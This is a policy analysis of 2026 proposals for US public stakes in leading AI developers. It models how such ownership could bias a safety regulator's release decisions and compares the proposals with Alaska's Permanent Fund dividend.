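# Public ownership of AI companies and its effect on safety regulation

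## How a public stake could change a safety regulator's decisions

A public stake is any claim a government has on a company's value or income, such as shares, options to buy shares, or a fixed share of revenue. In 2026 politicians and AI companies in the United States proposed that the government take such stakes in the leading AI developers and pass the gains to citizens. The proposed stakes ranged from 5% to 50%. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discussed a 5% stake in itself with the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The 50% figure came from a Senate plan that the media owner Michael Bloomberg attacked in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026).

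A government that can hold back an AI system it considers dangerous has a conflict of interest if it also shares in the profits. It then has a financial or political reason to decide against its duty, whether or not it does so. Officials can have a conflict of interest for years and still regulate strictly, so the conflict alone does not show whether owning a large share of an AI company makes a state a weaker regulator of it.

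### Forms of public stake

Ordinary shares give their owner part of the company's value and a vote at its meetings. Governments can also take non-voting shares, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price agreed now. A warrant pays off only if the shares rise above that price. A revenue share pays the government a portion of sales whether or not the company makes a profit, so the government gains from an early release even if the product loses money. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, put small non-voting holdings and warrants at the mild end of the range of public stakes, as a fair return from companies that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or access to chips.

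A government's control over a company is separate from its financial interest in it. A golden share gives a government special rights over certain company decisions and need not bring in any income. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. A passive stake gives a government a financial interest without board seats or independent use of votes. That interest still depends on the size of the stake, so a passive holding of 50% gives a government ten times the financial interest of an active holding of 5%.

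The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), the main international standard on how a state should behave as an owner, cover companies that a state controls, either through a majority of the votes or through an equivalent power such as appointing most of the board. They cover a minority holding only if other arrangements give the state decisive influence, so they probably would not apply to a passive 5% stake in an AI company.

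Most proposals would place the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that countries often build from oil or other resource income. Such a fund invests what it receives and pays some of it out each year under a payout rule, the formula or law that sets the amount. The money can go into the general budget or to a named purpose, such as the public computing facilities and worker retraining that Kalash suggested. It can also fund a citizen dividend, a regular cash payment to every eligible resident, as in Alaska. A delay to one AI product would barely affect a fund with thousands of holdings, but would have an immediate and noticeable effect on a fund that held only AI shares.

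People who want the public to share in AI profits often call those profits a windfall. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) gave the word a fairly exact meaning: profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. They wanted AI firms to promise to donate part of any such profits for the benefit of humanity, and to do so while the profits were still unlikely and the expected cost of the promise was therefore low. The donation would rise with the firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. On this scale, a firm that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about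 $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but argued that their clause needed only the consent of individual firms and could send money across borders. Unlike the 2026 proposals, the clause would not send the money through a treasury, so it would give no government a new financial reason to go easy on the donors.

### What a safety regulator can do to an AI company

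A safety regulator is a public body that can inspect, delay, restrict or penalise a company to prevent harm. The European Union has the clearest example for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of the most advanced models, get access to a model to evaluate it, require measures that reduce a risk, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with talks with the provider, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use the formal powers only when talks don't resolve the case.

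The United States has no equivalent statute. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, another leading developer, from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. The company responded by shutting off all access to both (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 news came that the administration had cleared a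 broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, described the result as licensing in all but name. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Governments delay AI releases for at least days or weeks, and in the United States they do so under rules that outsiders cannot read. A delay is the decision that most directly puts an owner's money at risk, because sales stop while competitors keep selling.

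### How ownership could weaken regulation

The simplest way a public stake could change a regulator's decisions is by making the government depend on the money. A finance ministry that has planned its spending around income from AI companies must fill a gap when a regulator stops a product. If the state receives a share of revenue, the gap opens as soon as sales fall. Shares in a company that pays no dividends bring in no cash until the state sells them, but if a fund holds the shares and pays out a fixed percentage of its value every year, a fall in AI share prices cuts the payment. Kalash would keep the returns out of the general budget for this sort of reason, though a legislature can come to rely on a fund's payout as it does on any other revenue. Corporate taxes already give every government some interest in company profits, and a stake increases that interest and ties it to a few specific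 companies.

With a citizen dividend, the pressure comes from voters. Households can see that a payment has shrunk but not the accident that a delay prevented, so a politician who defends the delay has to justify a known loss by citing a risk. Companies could tell the public that the regulator is costing every resident money. Kalash listed this kind of political cover among the benefits that AI companies stand to gain from a public stake.

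Ministers may also control both the holding and the regulator. The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive had pitched the 5% stake directly to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick had issued the order against Anthropic's models a few weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but he was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that he and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening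 access. The people who would negotiate a stake therefore already take part in decisions about releases, though none of this is evidence that money swayed anyone, since OpenAI's offer was still at a very early stage in July.

Organisational separation could protect a regulator from ministers, but informal arrangements can weaken that protection. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. The OECD guidelines mention friction within government when a regulator takes enforcement action against a company the government controls. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulating Public vs. Private Operators*, a reference work on utilities, adds that a government's promise not to interfere politically is less credible when the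 government owns the operator.

A public stake also gives officials a financial reason to protect the company's share price. The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by July 2026 its value had risen by nearly 400%, Axios reported, in a period when chip shares generally did well. A regulator who knows that a recall notice will reduce the value of a public fund by billions may wait for more evidence, or talk to the company privately when a public order is warranted. There are good reasons to talk to a company first, as the European AI Office does, but outsiders will find it harder to detect leniency in a private conversation than in a public order.

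A government that owns part of only one developer is also tempted to delay that developer's rivals, because it gains when they are late. The Center for American Progress raised a similar possibility about private wealth, suggesting that a president could hold back one company's model and clear the model of a competitor in which his family had invested. According to Axios, OpenAI wanted other AI labs to hand over similar stakes. Equal stakes would remove much of the reason to favour one lab over another, but the government would still have a reason to put the industry's interests ahead of caution.

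Finally, a public stake could change the incentives of individual regulators. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, drew on public choice economics, which studies officials as individuals who respond to incentives. He argued that regulatory capture, in which rules come to reflect the interests of the companies they bind, can arise without corruption through routine contact, especially in technical fields where regulators know less than the firms and tend to defer to them. Public ownership would add the employer's own financial interest to that tendency. An inspector whose finding would cost the treasury billions would have to defend it to superiors who may also be responsible for the fund's returns, and would know this before writing it down. Ball also noted that the Commerce Department bureau that enforces American export controls on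 AI chips lacks money and uses outdated computer systems, despite bipartisan support. A government that wants to avoid learning about a problem can leave its inspectors understaffed without giving an improper order.

Some commentators suspect that AI companies want a government stake because it could soften regulation. Kalash called a small state holding a possible form of "political insurance", cheaper for a company than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. Michael Bloomberg complained, in Fortune's (2026) summary, that a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with a profit incentive. These are predictions about motives, and none of the three supported them with data on what regulators do once their government owns part of a company.

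### How ownership could make regulation stricter

A government with a seat on the company's board could learn of worrying test results or a rushed release plan before the public did, which would narrow the gap in knowledge that Ball describes. But the regulator benefits only if the board member is allowed to pass the information on, and company law or the fund's own rules may forbid that. A regulator with the European Commission's powers can also demand documents and access to the model without owning shares.

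An owner can also vote for caution. Active ownership means using votes and talks with management, rather than selling shares, to change a company's conduct. A fund that gives up on persuasion can exclude the company on ethical grounds, which means selling its shares and not buying them again. A government with 5% of the votes can do little more than complain in public, but one with 50% could block the appointment of a reckless board. The Regulation Body of Knowledge notes that direct control of a public enterprise may cost a government less than direct control of a private one, but that financial incentives may work less well on it. For example, when a government fines a company it half owns, half of the fine comes out of the value of its own holding.

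A government gets both of these advantages only by using its stake, but the usual remedy for the conflict of interest is to leave the stake unused. Kalash wanted the government's voting rights capped or suspended, and wanted it either to take no board seats or to give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. The OECD guidelines, however, warn against an owner so passive or distant that company insiders serve themselves. A government that wanted a say over dangerous releases without a financial reason to allow them would be better off with a golden share or an ordinary safety law.

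The state would also bear much of the harm if an AI system helped to cause a disaster. It would pay for much of the emergency response and lose tax revenue afterwards, whether or not it owned shares in the company. If it did own shares, they would lose part of their value too. A fund that means to hold its shares for decades has reason to care about that loss even when the current minister does not.

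### A decision rule

A simple rule shows how large these effects would have to be. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to delay the release of a model. Let *p* be the chance of a harm that the delay would prevent, *H* the size of that harm in money, and *L* the full cost of the delay to society, which includes the company's lost profit as well as the benefits that users miss. A neutral regulator delays the release if

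*pH* > *L*

Now let the government own a share *a* of the company, let *V* be the company value that the delay would destroy, and let *w* be the extra political weight that decision-makers put on public money. The test becomes

*pH* > *L* + *waV*

*L* already includes the lost profit, so the added term counts the government's share of it a second time. When *w* = 1, officials treat each dollar of the government's lost profit as a two-dollar loss to society.

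In an invented example, the model has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm that a delay would prevent, so the expected harm, *pH*, is $10 billion. The delay costs society $8 billion, of which $6 billion is value the company loses and $2 billion is benefits users miss. A neutral regulator delays the model because the expected harm is greater than the cost of the delay.

| Share owned (*a*) | Extra weight (*w*) | Added term (*waV*) | Bar that $10 billion must clear | Decision |
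|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | $0 | $8.0 billion | Delay |
| 5% | 1 | $0.3 billion | $8.3 billion | Delay |
| 50% | 1 | $3.0 billion | $11.0 billion | Release |
| 5% | 7 | $2.1 billion | $10.1 billion | Release |
| 50% | 0 | $0 | $8.0 billion | Delay |

At *w* = 1, the decision flips once the government owns more than a third of the company. The neutral regulator accepts up to a 0.8% chance of disaster. That limit rises to 0.83% if the government owns 5% of the company, and to 1.1% if it owns 50%. A small stake changes only very close decisions, unless officials care about public money far more than *w* = 1 implies, as they might shortly before an election or a dividend payment. With a 5% stake, *w* would have to be almost 7 to flip this decision.

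For *w* to be zero, the people who decide on the delay must give the public holding no weight beyond its place in *L*. Their budget, promotion and re-election could not depend on the fund's returns, and neither could those of anyone able to overrule them. A separation rule is meant to ensure this. It is a legal or organisational rule that keeps the people who manage a public stake apart from those who regulate the company. The OECD has given governments similar advice about companies that both regulate and trade, including a call, reported by BusinessWorld, for the Philippines to separate those functions clearly. If a separation rule worked perfectly, the size of the stake would not matter, as the last row of the table shows.

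The rule leaves out the company value that an accident would destroy. If an accident would reduce the company's value by $400 billion, avoiding a 1% chance of it is worth $4 billion, so the company's net loss from the delay falls from $6 billion to $2 billion. A half-owner with *w* = 1 then raises the bar by only $1 billion, to $9 billion, and the regulator delays after all. If the accident would destroy more than $600 billion of company value, the stake becomes a reason for caution. These effects depend on officials looking as far ahead as the accident. A minister who expects to leave office within a year will feel the cost of the delay but may never answer for the accident.

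Real regulators may not start from the neutral position either. Ball expected groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, the healthcare industry and media companies, to lobby a central regulator to slow it down. A regulator who gave in to them and counted only $5 billion of the $8 billion cost would block releases that it should allow. A 50% stake with *w* = 1 would raise the bar back to exactly $8 billion, but only by coincidence, because the two errors need not be the same size.

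The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the chance that a new AI model will cause a disaster. Nobody knows what it is, and much of the evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model. An official who would prefer a release can favour it without openly giving any weight to public money, simply by accepting the lower of two risk estimates. From outside, that looks like an honest technical judgement.

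### What weaker regulation would look like

A regulator's motives are hard to observe, so the evidence has to come from its conduct. If ownership weakens regulation, a regulator would inspect companies its government has a stake in less often than comparable companies, or less often than it did before the government bought in. It would also impose smaller penalties for similar violations and take longer to act, which an investigator can measure as the time between the first warning and the first order.

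Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. A company may attract few inspections because it is careful, and a government may have bought into a company it already favoured, in which case the leniency came before the stake. Comparing the same regulator over time, or similar companies with different owners, can rule out some of these explanations. But such comparisons need public records, and there are few when talks are private and frameworks are unpublished.

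A change in the rules themselves is easier to see. Kalash proposed that any public stake come with a ban on giving the company immunity from competition law, liability waivers, preferential government contracts or protection from model-safety regulation. If a government bought shares in a company and then granted it one of these benefits but refused it to competitors, the decision would be hard to explain except as protection of the government's investment.

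## The 2026 proposals for public stakes in American AI companies

Between April and July 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and Governor Gavin Newsom of California each backed some form of public stake in the American AI industry. Only Sanders put his proposal in a bill. The others consist of a policy paper, private talks that leaked to newspapers, remarks to reporters and an online essay, so they still lack many of the terms that would shape a regulator's incentives.

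| Proposal | Who gives up shares | Size | Votes and board seats | Manager | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50% | Full votes, and as many seats as the shares allow | Seven-member commission inside the Treasury | The public, through cash payments and services |
| OpenAI's reported offer | OpenAI and, if they agree, the other leading developers | 5% each | No terms reported | A fund modelled on Alaska's | Residents, through dividends |
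| Trump's talks | Leading AI companies | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undecided | The public |

In an essay on June 26, Newsom proposed a federal fund that would own a major stake in the AI economy and use its revenue to support workers displaced by automation. The essay gave few details (Broadband Breakfast, *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details*, 2026).

### OpenAI's wealth fund and its 5% offer

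OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to all citizens. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that if machines create more of the value and workers less, most new wealth will go to whoever owns the machines. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited comments. It had received more than 400 by June.

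Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas about six months earlier, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Its later suggestions relied more on taxes. It said it was exploring a "digital dividend", which The Financial Express described as payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could finance long-term income support. Taxes would fund a dividend without giving the government shares whose value it would need to protect.

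On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join. The Tom's Hardware and Axios articles don't mention voting rights or board seats.

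Industry supporters of a public fund had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The government got its Intel shares under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but Axios expected a deal with the AI developers to need a new act of Congress.

### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in shares. Each company would issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to the Treasury, which would then hold 50% of the total. The new shares would have to match the existing share classes in proportion, so founders with high-vote shares could not keep control by giving the government ordinary ones. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to employees, it would owe the fund an equal number.

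The tax would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund from inside the Treasury Department. The president would choose its seven members, four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House, subject to Senate confirmation. Some seats would be for people with experience in AI, privacy or fund management, and others for representatives of labour and of public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party, which would still allow a party that held the White House and both chambers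 to give itself a majority.

The bill contains fairly strict rules against personal conflicts of interest. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They may not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years afterwards. Their pay is fixed regardless of the fund's returns, although the fund pays the commission's running costs.

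The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times essay, Sanders expected this to mean half of each board. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it appointed could put those goals ahead of the company's profits, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

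With half the votes, the commission could block a reckless plan that needed majority shareholder approval, but it could not pass a proposal if the other half opposed it. It also could not order a delay or inspect a model, because the bill gives it a shareholder's powers and creates no new safety regulator. Companies rarely ask shareholders to vote on a product release, so most of the commission's influence would depend on its directors.

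Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average month-end value, less running costs. It would choose how to divide the money between direct payments and needs such as health care, education and housing. No payout could require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described this as a ban on selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable.

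That would take very large dividends. The fund would start with about $7 trillion in shares, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year. Because the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay total dividends of $700 billion a year. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) put all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026 at close to $600 billion. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year. Anthropic, which was on course for its first profitable quarter, had annualised revenue of nearly $47 billion in May.

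If the payments depended on dividends, the government would have a reason to want AI companies to become profitable quickly and to distribute the profits instead of spending them on research or safety. The commission's goals might restrain its members, but they would not bind the members of Congress who had promised the payments. LPE Project, a publication on law and political economy, described an arrangement in which the government would regularly sell some of its shares or borrow against them. The government would then care more about share prices than about dividends. The bill may allow voluntary sales, since it forbids only payouts that require selling shares.

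Sanders's office argued that the companies would bear any losses in their value and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall in their value would leave Congress with less to spend the next year, and households that had come to expect a payment would notice the reduction.

### Trump's talks with the companies

Trump told reporters on June 5 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and similar companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that he would meet the companies soon and that the public could become "a partner" in the industry. Vice President JD Vance later said the president preferred shares to cash payments. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July.

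Senior officials had considered holding the shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in Trump Accounts, according to a Semafor report cited in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Trump Accounts, which launched on July 4, are a new type of individual retirement account for children.

These two options would give the government very different incentives. Shares in a child's account belong to the child, so they would not be a public stake. If a safety order cut their value, the treasury would lose nothing directly, though parents might still complain to politicians.

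Private donors already use this route. SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell gave shares in the company to the accounts of about two million children (Fortune, 2026). The rules in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* allow donors to give only publicly traded shares, which ruled out OpenAI's shares in July.

### What each resident would receive

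The United States has about 340 million residents. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year and gave all of it to them in equal amounts, they would receive:

| Fund's holding | Value | Yearly payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

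Hardly anyone would vote to protect a payment of $6 a year, so if a 5% stake in OpenAI softened regulation, it would probably do so through officials who wanted to point to a $42.6 billion asset that had grown under their management. Voters would be more likely to protect a payment of about $1,000, roughly what Alaska paid each resident in 2025. A family of four would receive more than $4,000.

Voters' reaction to a safety decision would depend on how much of their payment it put at risk. If a regulator delayed an OpenAI model and the company lost 10% of its value for a year, the payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI would fall by 63 cents. Under the Sanders bill, the payment would fall by about $6, because OpenAI is a small part of a $7 trillion fund. If the price recovered within a month, the loss under the bill would be about 50 cents, because the payout depends on an average of twelve month-end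 values.

A rule that cut the whole industry's value by 10% would cost each resident $103 a year under the bill, or $412 for a family of four. A large, diversified fund would therefore create little voter pressure over a single release, but a good deal over licensing laws, limits on computing power or a general pause. Companies would have a strong reason to oppose such measures together and to tell households how much they would lose.

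These figures assume that residents receive the whole payout in cash and that the fund has enough cash to pay it. The bill lets Congress spend some or all of the payout on services instead, and households would find it harder to trace a cut in services to a safety decision. If AI companies paid few dividends, the early payments could be far below $1,000, and voters might then press the government to speed up the industry.

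### Oversight during the same months

The proposals came as the federal government was starting to review AI models before release. On May 21, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. On June 2, he signed a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Taft, called it the first order to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI, and said that taking part might become an industry norm.

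| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Altman first pitches a government stake to the administration |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Public Wealth Fund idea |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary reviews; Sanders announces his plan |
| June 5 | Trump says the government may take stakes in AI companies |
| June 12 | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's two newest models |
| June 18 | Sanders introduces his bill |
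| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request |
| July 1 | Anthropic's models become available again |
| July 2 | Financial Times reports OpenAI's 5% offer |
| July 8 | News breaks that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

Tom's Hardware reported that the restrictions on Anthropic were the first American export controls on an AI model rather than hardware. It also relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval.

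Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who like Lutnick reportedly heard Altman's pitch for the stake, also has a role in the reviews. Under the June 2 order in the Federal Register, he helps design both the voluntary review and the classified tests of models' hacking abilities, while the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Sanders bill would put its fund in the Treasury, so the department would house the commission that owned half of each AI company while its secretary helped design the safety review of those companies' products.

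Altman had pitched a government stake more than a year before the June restrictions, so they cannot have given him the idea. Semafor also reported that the administration had discussed equity before its dispute with Anthropic. The restrictions may still have given OpenAI a reason to press harder, or someone a reason to leak the talks. Published accounts do not date the individual conversations, so the order of the news stories may differ from the order of events.

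There is also no clear sign that the administration demanded stakes in return for allowing releases. OpenAI got its clearance six days after the OpenAI story appeared, but Anthropic's models had come back the day before the story, although Anthropic had not indicated that it would hand over any shares.

Claims about OpenAI's motives are inferences. Altman says he wants to share the gains from AI with the public. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might want to befriend Trump or secure government contracts. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a small donation before a stock market listing costs OpenAI relatively little and earns goodwill when the public is anxious about jobs. OpenAI could have several of these motives at once, and the offer would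 create the same conflict of interest for the government whatever the motive.

On July 1 Altman also proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI. Axios suggested that this might let the government invest while regulating less strictly. Having the forum set standards would partly separate the owner from the regulator, as long as the American government did not control the forum too.

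A federal stake would have less effect on the states. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI at the time of the offer. They do not answer to the president, and a federal fund would not pay into their budgets, so a company that had gained the federal government's support would still have had to deal with them.

### Arguments for and against public stakes

Sanders argued that the public should own part of what AI companies have built because the companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without permission or payment. This argument supports giving the public a share of the money, but it does not by itself show that the government should have votes in the companies.

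He justified the votes with a second argument, about control. A handful of executives now decide how AI develops, and he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". He thought Altman's version gave the public too little control. California Insider reported that he also criticised Trump's June order as voluntary and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". He saw the choice as one between public owners and companies that mostly regulate themselves, so he had less reason to worry that public ownership would weaken a safety regulator.

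A safety law could also give the public the power to refuse. Blueprint for Free Speech cited two technology academics, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who wanted governments to influence AI the way they make airlines and drug companies balance profit with safety and the public interest. Governments don't need to own shares in those companies to do this. The senator would presumably reply that Congress has not passed such a law for AI, but it would have to pass his bill too, and a law that takes half of every large AI company is probably harder to pass than one that lets an agency delay a release.

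LPE Project defended the bill mainly as redistribution. It contrasted the bill, which would take shares without payment, with Trump's use of public money to buy stakes in more than twenty companies. Not paying for the shares makes the bill cheaper for taxpayers but has little effect on the conflict of interest, because a government loses as much from a fall in the share price whether or not it paid for its shares.

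Critics on the right disagreed about what the government would do with its shares. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system, with the state using AI companies to control citizens. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, expected a government with a stake to pay less attention to the public interest and more to "ensuring that its investment pays off". Only Chilson's objection is about weak safety regulation. Even very strict regulation would not remove the danger Sacks described, because officials could use it to make companies serve the government.

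The American Action Forum objected that the Sanders bill would place federal directors with the same agenda on the boards of competing companies. American competition law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors, because rivals that share directors may stop competing. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubted that anyone could enforce that ban when all the directors have the same legal goals.

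Some coordination might be desirable for safety. A company that delays a dangerous model alone may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas an owner of half of every company could ask all of them to wait. The bill's ban on coordination might prevent such a request, since a joint delay affects how the companies compete. A regulator with power over the whole industry could order the delay without this difficulty.

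Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote that the government should just tax the companies instead of taking shares in them. Axios listed alternatives including a share of pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Revenue from a token tax would rise with AI use, so a government that relied on it would still lose money when a regulator withdrew a popular model. A general tax on capital gains would depend less on AI because it draws on the whole economy, so it is a better choice for anyone worried that the government's financial interest would influence the regulator.

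Fortune (2026) raised a more basic concern that owning shares in AI companies does not make the companies pay for the disruption they cause. Still, the Hoover Institution cited recent polling in which a majority of American workers supported some form of public AI fund or dividend.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December, none of the proposals appeared to have produced a federal stake in a leading AI developer. When Sanders introduced his bill, now S. 4825, Roll Call noted that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service.

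By early July, OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to list their shares on the stock market, according to Tom's Hardware. A listing makes a later transfer harder, because thousands of new shareholders would bear part of the cost. But it also makes a company's shares eligible as gifts to Trump Accounts, since the Treasury accepts only publicly traded stock.

Some governments stood to gain from AI shares without any new law. In late October, Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans would profit from the AI boom long before the politicians' proposals took effect. A state that has to cover a shortfall in its employees' pension plan gains when the plan's investments do well, so such states already have a small financial interest in companies that their legislatures may want to regulate.

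## Alaska: citizen dividends and the oversight of oil

Alaska regulates the oil industry and also has a large public stake in it. When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it select about 103.5 million acres of federal land and required it to keep the mineral rights. In 1964 it selected land at Prudhoe Bay on the Arctic coast, where an oil company soon found the largest field in North America. As landowner, the state receives a royalty, a fixed share of the value of the oil. It also taxes the producers and inspects their pipelines and terminals. Since 1982 it has paid residents a dividend from its savings fund, which Sam Altman named as the model for his AI proposal.

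### How the Permanent Fund works

In September 1969 oil companies paid Alaska more than $900 million for leases around Prudhoe Bay. The state's operating budget that year was less than $125 million, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the legislature set up to investigate the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez. In 1976, with the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay almost finished, voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund must receive at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income. The amendment does not cover oil taxes, which the legislature can spend as it likes.

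The fund consists of a principal and an earnings reserve. The state can invest the principal but would need another constitutional amendment to spend it. Investment income goes into the reserve, which the legislature can spend by a majority vote. Legislators can also move money from the reserve into the principal to protect it against inflation, but in 2026 they made no such transfer for the second year in a row, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion and none of it went into protected principal* (2026).

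The first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid long-standing residents more than newcomers. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down, so the first payments, in 1982, were the same for everyone, $1,000. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court sets out the formula that followed. The fund's managers add up its net income for the last five years and take 21% of the total. The state sets aside half of that for dividends and divides it equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, 21% of the $20 billion total would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, divided among 600,000 residents, would pay each $3,500.

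In 2018 the legislature added a second payout rule. The state may now draw 5% of the fund's average market value over five years, down from 5.25% in the rule's first three years. Because of the averaging, if the fund lost a fifth of its value and did not recover, the draw would fall by only about 4% in the first year that the loss counted. In fiscal year 2026 the state drew $3.8 billion, which implies an average value of about $76 billion. The fund ended that year at $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026).

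The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), the state-owned company that manages the fund, reports that the draw now brings in more than oil and gas do and supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted revenue, which legislators can spend on anything. But the 2018 law does not specify how to divide the draw between residents and public services. The old dividend formula is still law, though legislators no longer follow it.

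| Year | Dividend per resident | What set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the original formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature; includes $662 of energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature; includes $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
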